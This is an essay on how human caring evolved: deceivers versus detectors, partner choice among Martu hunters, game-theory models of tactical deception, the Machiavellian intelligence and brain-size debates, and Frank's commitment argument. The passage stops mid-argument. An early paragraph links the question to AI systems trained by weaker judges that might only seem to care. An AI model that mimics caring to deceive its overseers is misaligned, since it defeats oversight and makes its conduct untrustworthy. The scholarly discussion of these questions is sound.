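# Deception, detection and the capability of judges in the evolution of human prosociality

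## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Human prosociality is people's readiness to help, share with and cooperate with others, including non-relatives. No other species cooperates with non-relatives to the same degree. Such altruism has puzzled biologists since Darwin because natural selection favours traits that raise an organism's fitness, roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave, and helping usually means giving up food, time or safety.

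Other people are part of the explanation. Humans live among neighbours who watch them, talk about them and decide whom to trust, and a person with a good reputation gets better partners and more help. But neighbours can reward only what they can see, so someone who looked generous in company and took advantage in private would get the same rewards while giving up less. If people really did come to care about one another, why did they, when seeming to care would have required less of them?

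One reply is that caring was hard to fake because the people judging were about as clever as the people they judged, so the surest way to look like a caring person was to be one. This claim about human evolution also comes up in debates on AI, where some argue that systems trained by judges weaker than themselves will not come to care. Testing the claim requires a few distinctions and one small game.

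### Why a trait evolved and what a person wants

A person has a prosocial motive, or cares, when they want another's good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for its own sake" by distinguishing instrumental desires from ultimate ones. Someone who wants a promotion and believes that their boss likes volunteers may come to want to help at the boss's charity. That desire to help is instrumental, and it would fade if the belief did. A chain of such desires must start with an ultimate desire, which does not arise from another desire in this way. Caring is an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. Many ultimate desires, such as the desire for revenge or the desire to do one's duty, are neither caring nor selfish, so evidence that people are not purely selfish is not by itself evidence that they care.

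Biologists use the word "altruism" differently. In their sense, an organism behaves altruistically when it lowers its own fitness and raises another's, whatever its motives and even if it has none. By this definition, a sterile worker ant is as altruistic as an animal can be. Confusing the two senses leads to a familiar cynicism, which the biologist Michael Ghiselin expressed in 1974: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." The cynic reasons that if kindness evolved because it benefited those who were kind, then kind people must secretly be seeking that benefit.

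In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West explain that an ultimate explanation covers why a behaviour exists, a proximate explanation covers how it works, and a full account needs both. People like sweet food because ancestors who liked it got more energy, but a child reaching for honey wants the honey and isn't thinking about energy. Philosophers use "ultimate" differently, and what they call an "ultimate desire" belongs to the biologist's proximate explanation because it is part of how the behaviour works.

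The same holds for caring, and parents are the clearest case. Suppose that looking after children well raises the number who survive. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that parents who really care about their children's welfare will then spread more of their genes than parents who only pretend to (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* retells his argument). The motive evolved because it helped spread the parents' genes, but it is still unselfish. Sober's argument shows that selection can produce caring, but not that it did so between unrelated adults, where the rewards for pretending are larger.

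Reciprocal altruism is the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that helping can evolve when the recipient is likely to return the favour. Some writers misread it in the same way, as a description of people who shrewdly keep count of favours. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, objects that the theory explains why helping spread and leaves the helper's motive open. Trivers himself proposed that one of the mechanisms was moralistic anger at cheats, which is an emotion rather than a calculation.

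Piccinini and Schulz, whose 2019 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, hold that how a desire came about matters too. If a person came to want others' good because wanting it brought rewards, Piccinini and Schulz consider the desire tainted by egoism, even if it is now ultimate. They still count it as altruism, but of a "non-classical" kind. They therefore disagree with the standard view mostly about classification, since a person with such a desire still wants others' good.

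### Choosing a hunting partner

Partner choice is the selection of partners from among several candidates. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016) introduce it in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* with the example of choosing someone to hunt with. A middling hunter who splits the catch evenly may leave you better fed than the best hunter in the camp, who would keep most of the meat. Partner choice rewards people whom others judge trustworthy.

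The example has a real counterpart among the Martu, Aboriginal hunters of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals from temporary camps and bring the catch back to a common hearth. Each hunter first divides her catch with her partner and then shares it with everyone present, so a good hunter often keeps little of what she killed. The women say that a major difficulty of hunting together is finding a partner who will split evenly. Bliege Bird and Power (2015), in *Prosocial signaling and cooperation among Martu hunters*, found that women who consistently gave away a larger proportion of their catch were more central in the network of hunting partnerships. These preferred partners were not necessarily the better hunters.

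Skill counts for more in some other societies. *Multiple Reputations* (2024), a review of research on how people judge competence and character, cites field studies of the Hadza in Tanzania, the Ache in Paraguay and the Chabu in Ethiopia in which strength or skill at hunting or farming made someone a more attractive partner. *Dyadic inter-group cooperation in shotgun hunting activities in a Congo Basin village* (2024) also points to several societies where hunters prefer skilled partners. People clearly look for both skill and fairness, but skill is easier to check. A carcass is good evidence of skill, while judging fairness means predicting how a candidate will act once there is meat to share, and candidates have a strong incentive to misrepresent that.

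In this example you are the evaluator, or judge, who decides from what you can observe whether to trust, reward, avoid or punish another agent. A mimic is an agent who shows the signs of caring without the motive. Your discernment is your ability to tell mimics from caring agents, and your false-acceptance rate, m, is the share of mimics you meet that you mistake for caring agents. If you accept three of every ten mimics, m is 0.3.

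Judges rely on signals, the acts or displays that change what they believe about someone. Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, state the usual condition for an honest signal, that honest senders must gain more than they lose by sending it and dishonest senders must not. In their model, one agent can first give something up to help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper with something. Agents who value the other's welfare find the help worth giving and later prove trustworthy. Agents who do not value it would lose more than they gain by helping, so they do not help and are not trusted. The judge in this model needs very little insight into minds, because it can go by whether the agent helped.

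A signal of good intentions can be as easy to give as talk or a cheap gift, and the judge must then guess whether the intentions are real. Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby suggest in *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) that this difficulty is why cooperation between non-relatives is so rare in nature. Helping kin also depends on a hidden fact, shared genes, but animals have reliable clues to it. A mother sees her own young born, and siblings grow up together. Intentions have no such clues, and individuals can both hide and fake them.

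The same three researchers tested whether people look harder for cheats when there is more reason to suspect one. Their subjects read about volunteers who were assigning children to school districts, then chose which cards they would turn over to find out whether anyone had broken the rules. Vigilance rose by about 20 percentage points when a volunteer's own child stood to gain, by about the same amount when the volunteers had the means to cheat, and by about the same again when the rule-breaking would be deliberate rather than accidental. So people care about the intention behind an act as well as its result, but the experiment did not measure how accurately they read intentions.

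Once judges look for mimics, an arms race can start. If judges notice that mimics share only in front of a crowd, mimics who also share in front of two or three people will do better. Judges who find out how people behave when they think they are alone will then do better too. Each improvement in deception selects for better detection, and vice versa, but the judges will not necessarily stay ahead.

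Heintz and colleagues ask what a motive to be good could add for someone who can already calculate when being good benefits them. They answer that such a person may wrongly conclude that nobody is watching, cheat once and lose their place in the group. A person with a prosocial motive makes the opposite mistake, being generous when it brings them nothing, but this often does them less harm. Having the motive matters more when others judge people by their motives, which they do because someone who helped for selfish reasons is less likely to help next time. If the judges are accurate enough, the best way to appear to have prosocial motives is to have them. However, the motive these researchers have in mind is largely a wish to think well of oneself and to have others do so, which is more than calculation but less than wanting another person's good.

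### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory's standard model of the temptation facing a hunting partner is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players meet once, and each decides whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
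| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You do better by defecting in both cases. Your partner can reason the same way, so you each end up with 1 when you could each have had 3.

Caring about a partner can change which move a player prefers. Barclay and colleagues describe how much one person values another by a ratio, the weight given to the other's welfare relative to one's own. Suppose a player with ratio s values each outcome at their own payoff plus s times their partner's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3s and defecting 5, so the player prefers to cooperate if s is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5s and defecting 1 + s, so the player prefers to cooperate if s is above 1/4. A player with s above 2/3 will therefore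 cooperate whatever the partner does. But s affects only the player's motives, so if the payoffs are numbers of offspring, a caring player who cooperates with a defector still has none.

Whether cooperation spreads depends on who meets whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with different payoffs, but the same reasoning applies to the payoffs used here. If a proportion p of the population cooperates and pairs form at random, a cooperator averages 3p and a defector averages 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is larger for every value of p. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors average 3, so cooperators dwindle over the generations. If instead cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, cooperators average 3 and defectors average 1, so cooperation spreads.

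Kinship can do some of this sorting, and so can judges who choose their partners. A judge who accepts a mimic gets 0 and the mimic gets 5, so caring can survive only while such errors stay below a threshold that depends on the payoffs and on how the judges choose.

### Seeing through a lie and being able to punish it

The claim that humans faced judges who were their equals can mean that the judges could read people well enough to detect a lie, or that they were strong enough to punish a liar. The encyclopedia's account of reciprocal altruism includes both abilities, since the animals must be able to identify cheats and punish them, but one can easily exist without the other. For example, a tyrant who is a poor judge of character has plenty of power but is surrounded by flatterers, while the tyrant's servants may see through their master completely and be unable to do anything about it.

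The difference matters because power alone can produce good behaviour without any caring. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* (2015) gives the example of a wholly selfish person who may never steal, simply because thieves go to prison. From the outside, that person looks just like someone who respects others' property out of concern for them. If our ancestors mainly had in common the ability to hurt one another, we should expect them to have evolved prudence, with good conduct that lapsed whenever punishment became unlikely. Selection can favour caring over pretence only if judges treat the two differently, which requires judges to tell them apart at least some of the time.

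Discernment is useless unless judges have some power to act on it, but that power can be modest. Bliege Bird and Power describe societies like that of the Martu as having no central authority and no punishment of free-riders. A Martu woman can respond to a stingy hunting partner by hunting with someone else.

### Three versions of the claim

The boldest version, the parity claim, is that caring could evolve only under capability parity, meaning that evaluator and evaluated have about the same cognitive ability. It implies that a species judged only by less capable minds would have evolved to appear caring without actually caring. Parental care is an apparent counterexample, because parents seem to care about their infants, who are far less capable judges. The claim is still worth testing if it is limited to caring between unrelated adults.

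A more careful version, the error-rate claim, is that judges needed a low enough false-acceptance rate, and that parity was how humans happened to achieve it. Heintz and colleagues' argument has this form, since it requires judges to be accurate but not to be as capable as the people they judge. A less clever judge might keep that rate low through long acquaintance, gossip or signals that are not worth faking. Two equally clever people might still deceive each other most of the time if lying is easier than catching lies. Testing this version would require measuring how often human judges go wrong and the highest error rate at which prosociality could still evolve.

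The no-judge claim is that caring arose mainly from causes that would have worked with nobody watching. One is parental care, and another is what Barclay and colleagues call a stake. You have a stake in me if your survival depends on mine, for instance because we defend the same camp. You then gain overall by helping me whenever your stake multiplied by my benefit exceeds what you lose by helping, even if no one ever learns of it. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans and Other Great Apes*, proposes that something like this happened on a large scale, when humans came to depend on one another for foraging and child care and developed more cooperative motives as a result. Tomasello's list of these motives includes a sense of fairness, a commitment to joint projects, and the sympathy that leads one person to put another's interests first, though only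 the sympathy is caring in the strict sense.

The no-judge claim is hard to separate from its rivals because people who depend on their partners also have more reason to choose them well. The conditions that gave humans a stake in one another would therefore have improved their judgment of one another too. Barclay and colleagues' own model includes both a stake that makes helping worthwhile and an observer who uses the help to decide whom to trust.

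## The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and the arms race between deceivers and detectors

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates, especially humans, became intelligent largely because they had to deal with other intelligent members of their own group. If this is right, human judges were hard to fool because their ancestors had long been trying to outwit one another.

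Before the 1980s most researchers thought intelligence had evolved for practical problems, such as finding food and making tools, and that complex societies were a by-product. The psychologist Humphrey (1976) doubted this in *The social function of intellect*. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and thought they had the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Even the cleverest techniques apes use in the wild take little invention, since a chimpanzee learns to fish for termites by trial and error or by copying an older animal. Yet apes can solve hard reasoning problems in a laboratory.

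Humphrey proposed that the hard problems apes faced came from dealing with other apes. A termite mound stays as it is while a chimpanzee works out how to get into it, but a rival reacts to what the chimpanzee does. Humphrey compared social life to chess, in which each player has to think ahead through the other's possible replies. He argued that once a society is complex enough, any heritable trait that helps an individual outwit its fellows will spread. Everyone then faces cleverer fellows, so selection favours further gains in cleverness. He called this a "ratchet" and expected it to stop only when intelligence became a burden, most likely because social arguments took more time than the animals could spare from feeding.

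Others had come close to this idea. Byrne traces it, in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, to Michael Chance and Allan Mead, who wrote in 1953 about the manoeuvring of male baboons, and to Alison Jolly, who in 1966 described lemurs that were highly social but inept with objects. Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted these papers alongside newer studies in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the hypothesis its name. The primatologist Frans de Waal had already used quotations from Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees form alliances.

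Despite its name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis covers friendship and reconciliation as well as deceit. Old World monkeys, for instance, groom unrelated animals who later help them in fights, and they make up with important friends after a quarrel. Byrne says that the ultimate benefits of such behaviour are selfish, while the means "may be altruistic, or not". The hypothesis therefore explains why primates are clever without settling whether they care about one another. Humphrey thought that sympathy, a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own, usually tempers the selfishness of social animals. He guessed that sympathy was adaptive but admitted that nobody had yet thought through its role in detail.

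### Tactical deception

Byrne and Whiten defined tactical deception as an animal's use of acts from its normal repertoire when another individual is likely to misread them, to the first animal's advantage. In one of their cases, a young monkey saw an adult monopolising a good food source and screamed. His mother, who outranked the adult, rushed over and drove it away, leaving him the food. The scream worked because young monkeys normally scream when attacked.

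Another case involves hiding a signal. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* retells an observation of a chimpanzee who heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him. Frightened chimpanzees bare their teeth in a "fear grin". This one worked his lips and face until the grin was gone before turning round.

Byrne and Whiten collected such stories from experts on many primate species. After adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group, they found unusually high levels of deception in baboons and especially in chimpanzees (Byrne and Whiten, 1992, *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*). They had no records from the strepsirhines, the branch of primates that includes lemurs.

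Neither case proves that the deceiver was thinking about another animal's mind. The young monkey may once have screamed for some other reason, found himself alone with the food, and learned the trick from the coincidence. Byrne thinks most records have an explanation like this, which requires only a good memory, fast learning and detailed knowledge of who supports whom. Records that suggest an understanding of others' intentions come mostly from great apes. The distinction matters because an animal that understands what others believe can invent new tricks and suspect tricks by others, rather than just repeat one it learned by luck.

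### How cooperation makes deception pay

Deception becomes worthwhile when individuals cooperate conditionally, helping those who help and refusing those who don't. If nobody helped, a deceiver would have nothing to gain, and if everyone helped unconditionally, a cheat could take the help without hiding anything. Conditional cooperation removes the open cheats and leaves the ones that cooperators fail to recognise, so cooperators benefit from scrutinising others more closely.

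*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) presents a simple model of this process. Pairs of individuals play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by *k* and raises the partner's by a larger amount *b*. The population contains three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators. Open cheats never help. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they conceal it, for example by waiting until nobody is looking or by lying about what they did. Concealment lowers their payoff by *d*.

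Cooperators help even an open cheat in a proportion *r* of encounters, perhaps because they have no record of that individual yet. They also fall for a deceiver's concealment with probability *q*. A deceiver therefore gets help whenever the concealment works or the cooperator would have helped an open cheat anyway, which happens in a proportion *q* + *r* − *qr* of encounters. This is in effect the false-acceptance rate, *m*.

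McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with *b* = 1.5, *k* = 0.5, *r* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.8, which makes *m* equal to 0.84. If concealment costs 0.1, a newcomer to a population of cooperators can expect these payoffs per round:

| Strategy | Payoff among cooperators |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Tactical deceiver | 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.1 = 1.16 |
| Open cheat | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 |

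Open cheats do badly because cooperators usually recognise them. Deceivers do better than the cooperators they exploit, so they spread. In general, deceivers can invade when *bm* − *d* is greater than *b* − *k*, that is, when *m* is above (*b* − *k* + *d*)/*b*. With these numbers the threshold is about 0.73. If *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, *m* drops to 0.6 and deceivers can no longer invade.

At this threshold, judges could wrongly accept deceivers in seven of every ten encounters and still keep them out. The threshold is this high because the helper loses little compared with the benefit. If the helper lost 1.0 instead of 0.5, the threshold would fall to 0.4. The model supports the idea behind the error-rate claim, that the outcome depends on how often judges go wrong, but the error rate they can tolerate varies greatly with how much the helper loses relative to the benefit.

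If deceivers do invade, they replace the cooperators and then have nobody left to exploit, while concealment still reduces their payoff by 0.1 per round. Open cheats, who avoid this reduction, then replace the deceivers, so both cooperation and deception disappear.

Deception can last only if it works less well as it becomes more common. McNally and Jackson thought this likely, because cooperators who meet many deceivers will learn what to look for. In a second version of the model they set *q* equal to one minus the share of deceivers, so that concealment nearly always works when deceivers are rare and nearly always fails when almost everyone is a deceiver. A few deceivers can then always invade a population of cooperators, provided that concealment lowers their payoff by less than helping would, but they need not take over. With the other numbers unchanged and *d*, the payoff lost to concealment,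 at 0.1, the formulas give a stable population of half cooperators and half deceivers, in which everyone averages 0.35 per round instead of the 1.00 that cooperators earned on their own. Doubling *d* to 0.2 cuts the deceivers to about a third. If *d* is so low that deceivers become too common, open cheats can invade and cooperation collapses.

The model covers only part of an arms race, because its cooperators learn to spot deceivers but never evolve to be better at it. It also does not represent motives, so it does not distinguish a conditional cooperator that cares about its partner from one that is just repaying favours.

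Its main prediction is that species that cooperate in more ways should also deceive more. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young. They compared these scores with the number of recorded deceptions, allowing for shared ancestry, the size of the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain, which handles much complex processing) and the number of papers published on each species. More cooperative species did deceive more, with a coefficient of 0.96 for free-living animals (*p* = 0.010) and 0.72 when captive animals were included (*p* = 0.005). These effects are sizeable because the deception scores were logarithms.

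The data are weak, though, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge. Almost all the records of deception are anecdotes, and a species that shares food occasionally scores the same as one that shares every day. People who watch cooperative species may also be more likely to interpret the animals' behavior as deceptive.

### A simulated explosion in cleverness

A full arms race needs abilities that evolve on both sides. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), Gavrilets and Vose simulated such a race to test whether it could produce large brains in a plausible time. Their populations had 50 to 150 individuals, about the size of early human groups. Males competed for mates using tactics they invented or learned from others. Genes controlled how easily a male learned a tactic and how many tactics his brain could hold. Bigger, better brains lowered an individual's chance of surviving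 to adulthood.

Each tactic had a value, and a male's score was the total value of the tactics he knew. The male with the higher score was more likely to win a contest, and males who won more contests fathered more offspring. Only the difference between the two scores counted, so a tactic that both males knew helped neither of them.

In Gavrilets and Vose's model, cognitive abilities barely changed for thousands of generations. A male who could learn but not store what he learned, or who had the storage but could not learn, carried the burden of a brain that did him no good. Eventually some males had both abilities and also encountered a tactic worth copying. Cognitive abilities then rose rapidly, in what Gavrilets and Vose call a "cognitive explosion", until the disadvantages of a large brain stopped the rise. With realistic settings, the explosion took 5,000 to 25,000 generations to begin,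 and high abilities evolved within another 5,000 to 10,000. They concluded that the mechanism could work in 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or roughly 200,000 to 500,000 years for humans.

The simulation shows that the ratchet is fast enough to be a serious explanation. It shows much less about deception, because it doesn't model lying or the detection of lies and represents a tactic only as a number that helps its owner to win. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (2020) uses the simulation to illustrate a broader theory, the "cultural drive" hypothesis, in which brains grew because good learners picked up useful skills of any kind. This theory is compatible with the Machiavellian hypothesis, since scheming could be one of those skills, but so could making stone tools or any other skill that was hard to learn, had to be copied accurately and helped its owner to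 reproduce.

### The dispute over brain size

If competition with rivals made primates more intelligent, species with more demanding social lives should have bigger brains, or at least bigger relevant brain regions. Researchers have tested this prediction for decades and still disagree about whether it holds.

*Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004) reports the result closest to the original idea. Species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, even after Byrne and Corp allowed for how much time observers had spent on each species. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect. The sample was small, with 18 species according to *Machiavellian Monkeys* (Zimmer, 2004). The correlation can't show whether deception selected for a larger neocortex or whether a neocortex that had grown for other reasons made deception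 easier.

McNally and Jackson later found that neocortex size no longer had a significant effect on deception once they included cooperation in their analysis. But their estimate of this effect in free-living animals was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) posed the main challenge to the social explanation. It covered more than 140 species, whereas most older studies had covered fewer than 50. It left out humans because their brains are exceptionally large. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters did, while neither group size nor mating system made a difference. In *Food for thought*, DeCasien (2017) gives two possible reasons for the link with diet. Fruit is harder to find than leaves and often has a skin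 that the animal must remove, so eating it may take more thought. Fruit also provides more energy, which helps to fuel a large brain. DeCasien still thought it likely that both physical and social pressures had shaped primate brains.

Byrne replies that brain size relative to body size is the wrong measure. He compares the brain to a computer, which is limited by its number of components, whatever the size of its case. Two species can have the same relative brain size but differ hugely in their number of extra neurons. On this view, relative size reflects the share of its resources a species devotes to its brain, so we would expect it to correlate with diet.

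Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses and found a pattern that fits this reply. Social measures correlated with absolute brain volume and neocortex size, while diet correlated with relative brain size. They also criticised DeCasien and colleagues' diet data as inconsistent with other published sources. Because many of the studies did not report effect sizes, Shultz and Dunbar had to combine *p*-values, which are evidence that a relationship exists but give little indication of how strong it is.

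Another reply is that most studies, including DeCasien and colleagues', used a statistical method that in effect assumes brains adapt at once to a new way of life. A species that recently began eating leaves may still have the brain of its fruit-eating ancestors. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, applied a method that allows for such delays to 128 species. They found that moves to more complex social systems led to larger brains for a given body size, and moves to eating leaves led to smaller ones. In their best model, diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size that body size did not. They suspect that the diet effect comes from the energy needed to digest leaves, and that the mental challenge of finding fruit matters less than DeCasien and colleagues supposed.

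Other recent studies also mostly find a role for food, but they disagree more about social life. *Why big brains?* (2021) found diet in all of its best models for primates, along with support for two measures of sociality. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, links the growth of primate brains to living in large groups as a defence against predators, and finds that brains could grow much only in species that ate more fruit. Food may therefore have limited how large a primate's brain could grow, while social life was one of the things that made a larger brain worth the energy it used. The social explanation has done less well outside the primates, as in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026), which covers octopuses and their relatives.

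Even a firm link between brains and social life would not show that deceivers and detectors drove each other's evolution. Most studies measure social life by group size or mating system, and large groups pose many problems besides deception. In *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates*, Dunbar now emphasises the stress of living together and the mental skills that hold a large group together.

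Byrne has also become more cautious. He no longer thinks the hypothesis can fully explain why some animals are more intelligent than others, though he still considers the challenge of living among familiar rivals important. Great apes show signs of understanding other minds, but many monkeys live in larger groups than any ape does. Apes stand out instead for their skill in getting and preparing food.

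This dispute matters less for the question of human judges than it might seem to. If fruit made our ancestors clever, it did so for both the judges and the people they judged. But we would then lose the reason to expect human minds to be especially good at catching liars.

### Why opponents in one species stay close in ability

Humphrey noted that a social animal's intellectual adversaries are "members of his own breeding community". An arms race among them therefore differs from one between predator and prey, which do not interbreed and where one side can stay ahead. Suppose a mutation makes its carriers better at deceiving. They have more offspring, which mate with the descendants of animals the carriers might have fooled, and after enough generations nearly everyone has the mutation. A mutation for better detection spreads in the same way. Since every individual both judges others and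 is judged by them, the same individuals end up with both mutations.

Gavrilets and Vose's simulation suggests that opponents stay closely matched. Its populations were genetically uniform most of the time, even while intelligence was rising fast. Genetic differences appeared only in short bursts, when a new mutation was spreading to the whole population. Copying had a similar effect on learned tactics, because a tactic gave no advantage against an opponent who had learned it too. Real populations vary more than this, and some people are clearly better schemers than others, but the gap between two people is small compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

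Deceiving and detecting may also draw on the same abilities, since a good liar has to anticipate how the listener will interpret the lie, and the listener has to work out what the liar wants them to think. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small artificial neural networks that played cooperation games against one another. More memory let networks recognise an opponent's strategy and adjust to it, and also let them mislead an opponent, for instance by posing as a cooperator. As strategies became more complex, selection favoured other complex strategies that could beat them, and no single strategy drove the arms race.

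Some evidence from real primates also suggests shared abilities. Shultz and Dunbar looked at which behaviours occur in the same species and found that deception clustered with coalitions, policing, tool use, innovation and social learning. This suggests a general intelligence with many uses, but a comparison between species does not show that an individual who lies well is also good at spotting lies.

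A fixed division of roles could break the parity between deceivers and detectors. If some members of a species only ever judged and others were only ever judged, selection could act on the two roles separately, for example through genes active in only one sex. Knowledge that people can't easily copy, such as a family's secret or a specialist's training, could also break it. The resources that brains need, by contrast, would stop both sides at about the same level, and the economists Heller and Mohlin have found that endless escalation is not a stable state in most games anyway.

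Equal ability also doesn't guarantee that judges will usually be right. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, simulated populations of 100 "actors", who could change their appearance, and 100 "reactors", who decided how much effort to spend on an actor. Reactors did best with an effort of 0.5, while actors always benefited from more. Reactors settled at 0.5 when actors had only one possible appearance, but when actors had more, they drew more effort than that from reactors, and the population never settled down.

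Selection can maintain a defence only against tricks in use, so the reactors' responses to all other appearances drifted at random. As a result, there was nearly always some unused appearance that would make them invest too much. When an actor stumbled on it, it spread quickly. The reactors then evolved resistance, but by that time another weakness had appeared. Enquist and colleagues add that people may be especially vulnerable to manipulation, because new tricks arise much faster through culture than through genes.

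Deceivers have a further advantage while they are rare. In McNally and Jackson's example, a successful deceiver gains 1.5 and the victim loses 0.5. If one partner in a hundred is a deceiver, even perfect detection saves a cooperator at most 0.005 per encounter on average, which is too little to justify much extra brain. The deceiver, meanwhile, benefits from concealment in almost every encounter. Selection could therefore make a species better at deceiving than at detecting deception, even if all its members have the same mind. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, observe that most communication within a species is nevertheless honest, which they attribute to the opposing pressures on deceivers and their targets. However, judges can miss many false signals even when they keep most signals honest.

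## When an honest disposition beats a faked one

An arms race between deceivers and detectors could end with people who are very good at faking kindness. Real kindness can spread instead only if it brings kind people a benefit that faking does not. Several thinkers have proposed that this benefit is trust, which other people extend only to those who seem to deserve it.

### Sham emotions

In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers argued that friendship, gratitude, sympathy and guilt evolved to regulate the exchange of help. Guilt, for example, leads a cheat to make amends before losing a useful friend. According to a Prospect essay on the economics of emotion, people feel more grateful for a favour that took a lot of effort than for an easy one, even if both helped them equally.

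Trivers saw that people could fake feelings such as guilt and gratitude. A cheat who feigns guilt may persuade a wronged friend that he has reformed, then cheat again. Someone who feigns gratitude may lead a benefactor to expect a return that never comes. If such deception works, selection favours people who can detect it. Trivers thought that people would look for the emotion behind a favour and distrust anyone who helped without feeling generous or guilty.

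He thought that everyone has both altruistic and cheating tendencies, and that the balance between them adjusts as people develop to suit the society around them. He did not conclude that honest people would win. The theory explains why people fake feelings and why others are suspicious, but not why someone who can fake a feeling convincingly would need to have it.

### A conscience that others can see

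In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank argued that a conscience benefits its owner if other people can detect it. He expanded the argument in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears she will go to the police. She gladly promises not to. But they both know she will have no reason to keep her word once she is free, so he can't release her. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could ruin the other, but few victims have such a crime to confess. Her promise would be enough, however, if breaking it would torment her and the kidnapper could see this.

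Frank calls such situations commitment problems and thinks they are common. In one example, two friends consider opening a restaurant, where one would cook, the other would keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. If both were purely calculating, they would either stay out of the business or ruin it. They could make it work if each could see that the other had a conscience. The same logic applies to less attractive emotions. A farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray into the wheat would lose more by suing than the wheat is worth. A calm farmer would therefore not follow through on a threat to sue, so the threat is more convincing from a farmer with a furious temper.

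*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) quotes Frank's definition of honesty as refraining from cheating a partner even when nobody could punish it. An honest person will therefore sometimes give up money with no return, even in the long run, as when she tips a waiter in a restaurant she will never visit again. In Frank's account, the feelings that lead her to accept such losses also make other people trust her.

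Frank's model does not specify which feelings keep a person honest. Someone who returns a lost wallet to escape a bad conscience may not care about its owner. Sympathy would also lead a person to return the wallet, and it does involve wanting the owner's good. Either feeling would make someone a safe business partner, so Frank's argument supports the evolution of real scruples more directly than the evolution of caring about others.

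Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, object that emotions cannot commit anyone in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. They accept that emotions can do so in an assurance game, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other will. Guilt can give a player in the first game the preferences of the second. Suppose that betraying a cooperative partner still brings 5, but also enough guilt to cancel 3 of it. Betrayal is then worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector causes no guilt, so it still brings 1, compared with 0 for cooperating. Like caring, though, guilt changes only the player's motives, so someone who feels it will still do badly without some way of finding partners who feel it too.

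### Signs that are hard to fake

The signs Frank has in mind include facial expressions, tone of voice, posture, breathing, sweating and blushing. People have limited control over most of these. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has an advantage whenever a deal requires trust.

Frank also suggests how such signs could have become reliable. In his account, emotions like guilt first evolved to control impulses, by helping people give up a small gain now for a larger one later. The physical signs were originally side effects, not attempts to impress anyone. Selection began to refine them for communication only after other people had gradually learned what they meant.

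Biologists call a sign an index if some physical or psychological constraint ties it to the quality it reveals. The depth of a toad's croak is an index of its size, because a small toad can't produce a deep croak. Koliofotis argues that expressions of emotion are indices too. Unlike a gift, an index can be honest even if it takes few resources to produce and nobody punishes fakes.

### Why honest people and mimics coexist

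Reading such signs takes time and attention, which reduces honest agents' payoffs in Frank's model. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for being betrayed) can illustrate the result. Suppose that inspecting the candidates lowers an honest agent's payoff by 0.6 but guarantees finding an honest partner. Honest agents who inspect then get 2.4, while mimics, who can deal only with one another, get 1, so honest agents become more common.

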